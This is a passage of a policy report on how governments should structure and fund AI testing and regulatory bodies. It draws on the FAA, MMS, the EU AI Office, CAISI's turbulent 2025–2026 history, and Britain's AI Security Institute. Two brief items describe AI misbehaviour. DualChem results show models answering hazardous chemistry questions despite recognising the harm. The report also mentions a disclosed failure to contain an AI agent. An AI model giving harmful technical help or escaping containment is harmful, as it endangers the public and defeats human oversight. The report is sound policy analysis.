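Congress made a smaller change at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics said the FAA had been too lenient with a fast-growing airline. That October, Congress made safety the agency's highest priority and reduced, but did not remove, its duty to promote the industry. Biber quotes the law as it stood in 2000, which still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

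A narrower mandate does not guarantee a regulator's independence. Even with a narrower mandate, the FAA remained close to the companies it regulated, and it left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the airliners then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and spilling several million barrels of oil. Government investigators reported soon afterwards that MMS staff at an office in Louisiana had accepted lunches, sports tickets and hunting trips from the industry. Within about a month of the explosion, the interior secretary announced that he would divide the agency's "three distinct and conflicting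 missions". The revenue office opened that October, and the leasing and safety bureaus separated a year later.

Japan reached the same conclusion after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the government moved oversight to the environment ministry.

### The correction in the other direction

A regulator responsible only for safety can fail in the opposite way, by being too cautious. It will be blamed if it approves a reactor that melts down, but not if it discourages a company from building a reactor at all. Since Congress tightened US drug rules in 1962, critics have similarly complained that slow reviews keep useful medicines from patients.

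By 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress thought the NRC had become too slow. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, directing the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security as well as its safety, and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

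The order noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had begun commercial operation, compared with 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. That comparison overstates the regulator's effect. Power companies also cancelled reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and construction costs rose sharply.

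The ADVANCE Act left the job of developing nuclear power with the Department of Energy, so it did not recreate the AEC. A duty to consider the harm from delay is weaker than a duty to make an industry grow. A regulator with the weaker duty has to justify a six-month review, but its head doesn't have to explain to Congress why the industry had a bad year. A similar duty could guard against excessive caution in AI regulation without giving the regulator a dual mandate. How well this works depends on the wording, since an instruction to weigh an industry's contribution to national security could, in practice, come close to an instruction to promote the industry.

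### What the systematic evidence shows

Disasters draw attention to the combined agencies that failed rather than the ones that did well. To get a broader picture, Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies using scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008. The scores ran from 0 to 100 and measured how far each programme had met its goals. Carrigan averaged them for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

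The 95 agencies that did no regulating scored 56.2 on average, the 11 that only regulated scored 63.3, and the 38 that did both scored 47.9. George W. Bush's budget office gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation, so Carrigan adjusted for political leaning and funding in one test and for differences between government departments in another. In each test, agencies that did both still scored about 9.5 points lower, roughly 20% of their average score.

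Combined agencies did no worse at regulating than at their other work, scoring 49.0 on regulation and 48.2 on everything else. This contradicts the common belief that they sacrifice regulation. It also fits poorly with Biber's theory, though the scores may not capture the goals Biber has in mind, which are hard to measure and therefore hard to grade.

Carrigan then tested whether confusion about goals explained the gap. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Accounting for this shrank the gap by only 14%. Carrigan attributes much of the rest to coordination. Governments often combine jobs because the people doing them depend on one another, and such work is difficult whether one agency does it or several.

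If that is right, splitting an agency moves the coordination problem without solving it, and the 20% gap is a poor guide to what a split would gain. The study compares different agencies and doesn't follow any of them through a split. It also includes only 11 pure regulators. Finally, an agency can meet its yearly targets and still miss a rare catastrophe.

Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. An AI office would face this conflict if it sought a research partnership with a developer while deciding whether to fine it. But Carrigan's formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that combining conflicting missions can still be better than separating them when the work behind them needs coordination.

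### Why the offshore oil case is weaker than it looks

Carrigan gives good reasons to doubt the usual explanation that MMS was lenient with oil companies because it also collected money from them. The agency's revenue staff and offshore regulators barely worked together. In 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators were in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado. When an oil company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff didn't pass the correction on, so the revenue staff couldn't check that the company had paid the right amount. Congress also criticised revenue collection far more often than regulation, which would be odd if the agency had sacrificed regulation to collect more revenue.

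Critics also pointed out that Congress let MMS keep some of the rent from oil leases. But this rent came only from leases that weren't yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. If the arrangement had any effect, it should have made the agency slower to approve drilling.

Leasing and regulation, on the other hand, were not separated. The government had deliberately joined them in 1982 because two agencies had previously shared the work, which led to neglect, duplication and turf wars. Carrigan doesn't claim that MMS was a good regulator, but argues that a separate safety agency would have come under the same pressure, because from the mid-1990s Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted more drilling. In 2006, for example, Congress opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been off limits.

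This second argument is harder to check because it concerns what an agency that didn't exist would have done. Carrigan accepts that a separate regulator might have resisted the pressure somewhat better. The pressure may have been so one-sided because oil spills were historically low until the agency's last year, and a long run without a large accident made drilling look safer than it was. Judging an AI regulator by the absence of disasters so far could likewise make AI look safer than it is.

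### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union has given one office the jobs of promoting and regulating AI, with fairly little separation between them. The European Commission (2024) set up the AI Office inside its department for digital policy and made it subject to that department's yearly management plan. Kroet (2024) reported that the office grew out of an existing AI unit and that its first head had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry.

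The EU AI Office divides promotion and enforcement between units. According to Digital Watch's *EU launches AI Office to regulate AI development*, one unit enforces the AI Act and another looks for dangers in powerful models, while others fund research and encourage investment. The European Commission now lists six units and more than 125 staff. But all the units report to the same head. The lead scientific adviser's job also covers both innovation and adoption and model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

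For its first two years, the office had little power that it could abuse or fail to use. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2, 2026, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

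The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, also expanded the office's jurisdiction. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office alone now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has advertised 40 new posts in two of the office's units.

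The same package also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. Rules for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products moved to August 2, 2028. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the omnibus also introduced new sandboxes in which companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

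Some critics see the delay as a victory for promotion over safety. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, quote the head of one advocacy group, who said the omnibus would "let loose unsafe AI systems". Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards. Without the delay, companies would have had to prove that they complied before there was a finished benchmark.

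The delay is weak evidence against the office's dual role. The Commission proposed the delay, but the European Parliament and the member states had to approve it, and they could also have delayed rules enforced by a fully separate regulator. They also kept the duties of general-purpose model makers on schedule and added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. A better test will come when the office has to decide whether to fine a European developer that its other units are trying to help.

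### China, Japan and South Korea

China divides the promotion and regulation of AI among several agencies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that Chinese policy treats AI as a strategic industry, as infrastructure with security obligations, and as a channel for online content. Broadly, the economic planning agency and the industry and science ministries promote AI, while the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, leads in controlling what AI services may generate and do.

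The two sides also negotiate. In April 2023, the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI under its own name. Seven bodies, including the planning agency and both ministries, issued the final version that July. It was milder, and it exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public. This resembles what Biber calls the "agency as lobbyist", in which one agency can argue against another's decision but can't block it. The Communist Party leadership has authority over all these bodies and can settle a dispute quickly because it doesn't have to persuade an independent court or legislature. A democracy that copied the division of labour would not have an authority that could settle disputes this way.

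Japan has chosen promotion with very little regulation. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, with every minister as a member. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act contains no fines, so officials must use other laws to punish a company. Combining promotion and regulation does little damage here because the headquarters has no licences to grant or penalties to waive. The Act's weakness is that it makes nobody responsible for stopping a dangerous model.

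South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is much closer to a dual mandate. The Ministry of Science and ICT both supports the industry and enforces the rules, which include labeling AI-generated content and managing risks from high-impact uses and the largest models. It can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. But fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. The European maximum is hundreds of times larger, so the Korean ministry has less to gain from being strict and companies have less reason to lobby it.

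### When each option is the better choice

A dual mandate works best for a body that measures, advises and writes voluntary standards. Its two goals mostly support each other, companies have a reason to talk to it, and few of its decisions cost them much. A dual mandate also suits a country with few specialists, because a government that can find only 40 people able to test a frontier model would be unwise to split them between two agencies.

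Separate bodies become the better choice once officials can block a release or impose a large fine. The two goals then conflict directly, and the benefits of strictness are hard to measure while its drawbacks are obvious. Biber expects agencies to neglect a goal under these conditions. Separation also requires enough specialists for both bodies and a reliable way to share test results. Without these, the government may repeat the turf wars that led to the creation of MMS.

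Housing promotion and regulation in separate divisions of one agency is a reasonable compromise when both depend on the same scarce testers and confidential data, provided that test results pass freely between the divisions and promoters are kept out of enforcement decisions. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) had an internal barrier that kept production figures from the people who needed them. To protect enforcement decisions in an AI agency, the law could, for example, give the head of enforcement a separate budget and a fixed term, and allow that person to open an investigation without asking the agency's director.

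Biber also describes an arrangement in which one agency makes decisions and another can veto them on a single ground. American wildlife officials have this power over federal projects that might wipe out an endangered species. An industry ministry could run AI policy while a small safety body could veto a model that failed a defined test. A veto protects a neglected goal better than advice does, but it invites lawsuits, and the safety body would need its own technical staff to use it well.

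Governments may want to begin with one body and divide it as its powers grow. The split is harder when staff work closely together. The US Interior Department moved revenue staff out of the Minerals Management Service within months because they already worked apart, but it needed almost a year and a half to separate leasing from safety, where staff shared studies, offices and procedures. A founding law can make a later split easier by keeping enforcement records and staff separate from the start, and by requiring the split before the body receives any power to stop a release.

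## Placing the body in government and making it last

Where a government puts its AI body largely determines who can give it orders. The choice also affects which companies will cooperate with it, what secrets its staff can see and how easily the next government can close it. The ratings below are rough judgements, and a strong founding law could improve several of them.

| Home | Access to models and intelligence | Speed | Secrecy | Trust abroad | Protection from political pressure |
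|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards agency** | Good with companies, weaker on intelligence | Slow on standards, faster on tests | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| **Economic ministry** | Good with companies that want its help | Moderate | Moderate | Mixed, since it also promotes domestic firms | Low |
| **Security services** | Best on intelligence, but companies may be wary | Fast in an emergency | Highest | High among close allies, low elsewhere | Moderate, though outsiders can't see the pressure |
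| **Head of government's office** | Strong, since few companies refuse | Fastest | High | Depends on the leader | Lowest |
| **Independent commission** | Strong if it can demand information | Slow, since members vote | Moderate | Fairly high | High where courts enforce it |
| **Endowed body outside government** | Weak, since it relies on goodwill | Slow | Low | High if people trust its funders | High against ministers, lower against funders |

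CAISI combines two of these options because it is part of NIST, a standards agency inside an economic ministry. NIST can't fine anyone, so a developer takes little risk by showing it an unreleased model. Testers in a civilian agency can still have access to secret information. CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings, and NIST says specialists from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who work on AI and national security.

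The drawback is distance from decision-makers. In June 2026, the White House published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The next month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI was absent.

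Moving the body into the security services would solve that problem but create others. CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency. Analysts in the Wall Street Journal article doubted that this would continue under security agencies. They also thought developers might change their release plans if they feared security officials would slow them down.

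Placing the body in the head of government's office offers speed and influence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that supporters of moving CAISI closer to the president think the move could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

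An independent commission usually has several members who serve fixed terms, and the head of government can remove them only for a reason set out in law. This protection has become unreliable in the United States. *Actions Taken by U.S. Representative Ed Case in Opposition to Trump Administration* (Office of Congressman Ed Case, 2026) lists lawsuits over attempts to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Product Safety Commission and two labour boards. In 2025, the Supreme Court let several of these dismissals take effect while the cases continued. An American designer therefore shouldn't rely on fixed terms alone, though they may work well in countries where courts enforce them.

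### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

CAISI began in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*.

The institute had already come close to losing its staff. On Trump's first day in office, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and have weak job protection. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that nearly everyone at the institute was probationary. The administration later clarified that it wasn't ordering agencies to fire probationary staff. A new body is fragile partly because so many of its staff are recent hires,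 whatever ministers think of its mission.

The renaming in June 2025 left most of the institute's work in place. Its leadership became much less stable in April 2026, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. He lost the job four days later, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) to the commerce secretary. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

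Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A department official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISI's acting head since then.

In June 2026, White House officials ordered CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put into effect a new executive order, which gave a role to the director of the National Security Agency, among others. The Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. Officials had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

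The reported halt drew attention from both parties in Congress. The office of Senator Budd, a Republican, released a letter asking two White House officials about it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The halt was supposed to last only while officials carried out the order, but CAISI was still not publishing in November.

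The second name change followed an executive order of September 29, 2026, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order covers only non-statutory documents and changes no law. CAISI had no founding statute to fix its name, so it became CAISSI.

On October 12, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA's summary, they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. But a Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, so the move would formalize influence they already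 had. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

| | Start of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI |
| Permanent director | Elizabeth Kelly | None |
| Source of orders | NIST and the commerce secretary | The same, plus informal reporting to the White House |
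| Public test results | Yes | No |
| Tests of unreleased models | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Yearly funding | About $10 million | About $10 million |

Losing public results matters more than either name change. Officials can still learn from the tests, but outside researchers can't check the methods, and a hospital or a foreign government can't use the findings.

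### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defence research chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members.

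The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its deadline falls no earlier than February 2027. It will send the report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists subjects ranging from cybersecurity and civil liberties to standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

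A task force of this kind can bring powerful people together quickly, which a small office in NIST can't do. But it doesn't test models, and it treats industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Its charter allows the president to extend its work or transfer its functions to an agency. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. The reported plan for CAISSI would leave the White House with two lines of command on AI, because the three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross instead of Clayton.

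### Which agencies survive

Political scientists once regarded government agencies as almost immortal. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of 175 American agencies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. But David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that about 60% of agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997, and that the risk was higher when opponents of the politicians who had created an agency came to power.

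One likely reason for the difference is that Kaufman started with agencies that had already survived their early years. CAISI is three years old, so Lewis's agencies are the better comparison. In a later book, Lewis found that agencies more insulated from the president tended to last longer. This doesn't prove that insulation made them last, since Congress may insulate agencies that already have wide support.

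An office can also disappear without a change of government. The Energy Department dissolved its Artificial Intelligence Technology Office during Biden's presidency and gave much of the work to other parts of the department, according to FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups*. In Britain, by contrast, the Labour government kept and renamed the AI institute that its Conservative predecessor had founded in 2023. The institute's yearly budget is about eight times CAISI's.

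An agency can survive but become much weaker, which a count of closures doesn't show. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends American infrastructure against hackers, had about 3,300 staff in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, a fall of 28%. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* reports that CISA's parent department now wants to recruit about 600 people, although the president's budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions. Rebuilding could take a year or longer.

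The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office is an even closer parallel to CAISI. The law requires it to publish its annual reports online. The office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after an order from the defence secretary, and later moved its reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. The official reason for the login, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), is that adversaries could use AI to profile American military weaknesses from the reports. That worry may be genuine, but some of the reports had been public for years.

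### What could protect an AI body

If a statute creates the body, only the legislature can abolish it or change its legal duties. But a statute alone doesn't preserve an agency's staff, since CISA and the weapons-testing office both have one and still lost staff. A statute helps more if it also sets a minimum level of activity, such as a yearly number of tests.

A fixed term would have made it harder to remove Burns after four days. The law also has to cover vacancies, because a government can avoid appointing a protected director by leaving an acting one in place. Senior scientists may need similar protection, at least during the body's first years, when nearly all its staff are recent hires.

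If the body has funding for several years, a hostile government must take the money away openly instead of leaving it out of the next budget. The weapons-testing office shows why the law should also stop ministers from cutting or diverting the money partway through the year.

Support from several departments makes a body harder to close, because each department that uses its tests would have to replace them. CAISI's interagency taskforce could create this kind of support. However, answering to several bosses can be worse than answering to one. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over model testing and thought the June order assigned work that CAISI already did to a new group.

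Outside users can help too. OpenAI, for example, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and responsibility. But a testing body whose main defenders are the companies it tests risks regulatory capture. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argues that CAISI's role as industry's main point of contact departed from the institute's earlier mission, which also involved academics and civil society.

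NIST also has a consortium of about 280 organisations that advises on AI measurement, which could have widened CAISI's political support. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or achievements. People rarely campaign for work they haven't seen, so the ban on publishing probably weakened that support as well as CAISI's usefulness.

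### The bills to put CAISI into law

Two bills would give CAISI a basis in statute. One is the House's AI Security and Innovation Act, as it stands in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The other is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell. Separate bills would regulate AI developers.

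| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST |
| Leadership | A director without a fixed term | NIST's director, with no separate head |
| Money for the centre | Up to $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | No amount in the section that creates it |
| End date | Five years after enactment | None in that section |
| Publication | The director may publish evaluations | NIST's director may publish combined, anonymous data |
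| Outside users | Consultation with small firms, academics and nonprofits | A consortium that NIST must consult every quarter |
| New regulatory power | None | None |

The House bill would address several of the problems CAISI has in 2026. It would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director advise the National Security Council directly. The centre could also hire up to 15 technical experts at higher pay than ordinary civil service rules allow.

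The bill would still give CAISI little protection. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill would not stop the secretary from dismissing one who published an unwelcome result. The $20 million it authorises would double CAISI's present funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The Senate bill would build a stronger base of outside users through its consortium, and NIST would have to report to Congress every year on the members' contributions. However, the bill's secrecy rule might make it hard to bring in specialists from the intelligence agencies, because only the company and the centre could see material that the company had marked confidential.

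Neither bill appears to have become law as of December 2026. In November, CAISI still had an acting director and funding of $10 million a year, and its name was not the one used in either bill. Supporters will have to reintroduce either bill if both houses haven't passed it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### An endowed institute outside government

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes putting some of the work entirely outside ministers' control. Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, wants an independent institute far from any political capital, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. Donors would give it an endowment that they could never take back. To cover its budget by spending 4% of the endowment each year, the institute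 would need $300 million to start.

The model is RAND's early work on nuclear strategy. Over about fifteen years, RAND and researchers connected with it developed ideas such as second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Wallsten thinks AI policy lacks comparable ideas and wants scholars to study how AI companies and states compete, and whether safety rules change their behaviour.

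Funding and influence don't guarantee survival outside government either. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although the institute had both. Wallsten therefore prefers a freestanding body to a university centre. Donors could still shape that body's work by choosing its first board and research plan. To limit this risk, Wallsten suggests conflict-of-interest rules and ways for outsiders to challenge the work.

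The institute would not need access to companies' private models, so it couldn't replace CAISI. It could work out what a government should do if a model passes a dangerous threshold, but it couldn't tell officials when an unreleased model had passed one. A country that could afford only one would probably do better to fund the testers. If it could afford both, the endowed institute could also assess how good the government's tests are.

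### The danger of too much protection

Voters may elect a government because it promises a different AI policy, and a protected agency could obstruct that policy for years. Wallsten warns that long-lived agencies develop interests of their own and become nearly impossible to reform or close. RAND had great influence without democratic oversight, and critics blame its faith in rational behaviour for serious misjudgements in Vietnam.

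A detailed statute can also become outdated. The Senate bill gives the centre 17 functions, including listing high-priority occupations for AI training. If some of these functions become pointless in three years, staff will still have to carry them out until Congress changes the law. The House bill handles this better by letting officials update the definition of the AI systems the centre covers.

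A weakly protected agency under a minister's close control may answer to the president but still tell Congress very little. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees NIST, said in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint concerned the whole department, not CAISI in particular.

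The House bill's five-year limit would force Congress to reconsider the centre regularly, but it would also let opponents close it by doing nothing, perhaps just as a new danger appeared. A compulsory review every five years, without automatic closure, would carry less risk.

A government can also protect the body's measurements while leaving policy to elected politicians. Ministers would decide which risks matter most and what to do about a dangerous model, but they couldn't change a test result or dismiss the person who reported it. Some findings need to stay secret, such as instructions for exploiting a security hole. The law could require a minister who withholds one to give the order in writing, set a date for reviewing it and send the full result to the responsible committees of the legislature.

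## Giving it the staff, money and access to understand AI systems

A testing body that ministers can't censor still needs enough people, money and access to find anything out. Money for tests is easier to justify than most safety spending because one test can help a country both handle new risks and gain a strategic advantage. In October 2026, for example, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that the answer could be used for harm.

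These results show where safeguards are weak, and the same questions can show how American and Chinese models compare. But good tests take time to build. Scale and CAISI's first test appeared 20 months after they announced their partnership in February 2025.

### What a testing centre costs

In May 2026, IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the administration had given it. The centre had about $15 million for the year: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund. With $26 million a year, a limited centre could test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, but would have little time for industry or partners abroad. With $84 million, an equipped centre could test more models more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI, and help run the AI Action Plan's proposed warning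 network.

Most of the money would pay for people. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by about 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives roughly $350,000 per post. It adds 10% for further overheads, then 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Without these additions, the equipped centre's $84 million leaves $64.7 million for posts ($84 million ÷ 1.18 ÷ 1.10), enough for about 185 people. About 160 to 170 of them would be technical, using IFP's assumption of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

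| Yearly budget | Posts if all the money went on staff | Posts after IFP's allowances | Money for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (from Congress, without the loan) | 29 | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 43 | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $26 million (limited centre) | 74 | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million (equipped centre) | 240 | 185 | $5.7 million |
| $850 million (IFP's British comparison) | 2,429 | 1,871 | $57.6 million |

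IFP based its estimates partly on conversations with people at AI evaluation organisations, who may favour a bigger centre. But the estimates may be too low because of an assumption that seems optimistic. IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs major changes, so the engineers who build the first tests can later run them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which is why DualChem's questions are kept from models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, has also reported that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If tests stop being useful within a year or two, the engineers will have to keep replacing them.

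IFP estimates that the United States would spend $850 million if it gave its testing centre the same share of the government's budget as Britain does. That figure looks high. Britain's institute receives £66 million a year, out of public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion. The same share of American federal spending, which is roughly $7 trillion, would be about $355 million.

Absolute amounts are a better guide to need than share of budget, because testing a frontier model costs about as much in a small country as in a large one. Britain's £66 million is about $88 million, close to the cost of IFP's equipped centre. But the two figures aren't independent, because IFP compared its estimates with staffing at the British institute.

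### What Congress has provided since

CAISI probably has less money at the end of 2026 than when IFP made its estimate. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30. Unless CAISI saved some of the loan, its budget has fallen by a third. Under the table's assumptions, that means 11 fewer posts.

The remaining $10 million comes from a spending deal that congressional leaders published in January 2026. The deal allowed "up to" that sum and directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

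For fiscal 2027, the White House asked for $27 million, slightly more than the cost of IFP's limited centre. By late November, Congress had not finished its 2027 spending bills. A stopgap law was holding the Energy Department's funding at its 2026 level until December 11, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. CAISI appears to have been in the same position, since its funding was still $10 million.

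Both parties say they want to spend more. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill on CAISI, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right number. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason for the withdrawal, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling was $20 million, which is why the bill contains that figure.

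The administration could also act without waiting for Congress. IFP points out that NIST's leaders can redirect about 70% of a research account worth roughly $1.1 billion, and that other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them. But the January deal limited how much NIST could redirect by barring agencies from cutting any programme's money or staff by more than 5% without approval from Congress.

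### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the usual model for a well-funded testing body. In an article on Germany's plans for a similar institute, LawAI (2026) attributes its success partly to flexible hiring, priority access to computing power and better pay than the rest of the civil service. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. (ABC News' figure of about eight times leaves out the loan.)

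Like CAISI, the British institute has no power to regulate and tests models with developers' consent, but its findings are much easier to see. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, which describes the model and its test results. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the institute found and none from CAISI. This suggests that money and staff make a difference, but CAISI may have found weaknesses that the cards don't list, since it tests partly in classified settings and the White House had ordered it to stop publishing.

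The institute also has good connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. By contrast, Transformer found little sign that CAISI's tests affected the US administration's decision in June 2026 to use export controls to block Anthropic's strongest models, even though CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline.

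The British body began as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new focus resembled the one CAISI received four months later, but the British institute kept growing and publishing.

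The institute's work carries risks. In the summer of 2026, it was among several organisations that disclosed a serious failure to contain an AI agent, according to LawAI. A government that wants to test powerful agents therefore has to pay for secure computers and for people who know how to isolate the agents.

### Germany's new institute

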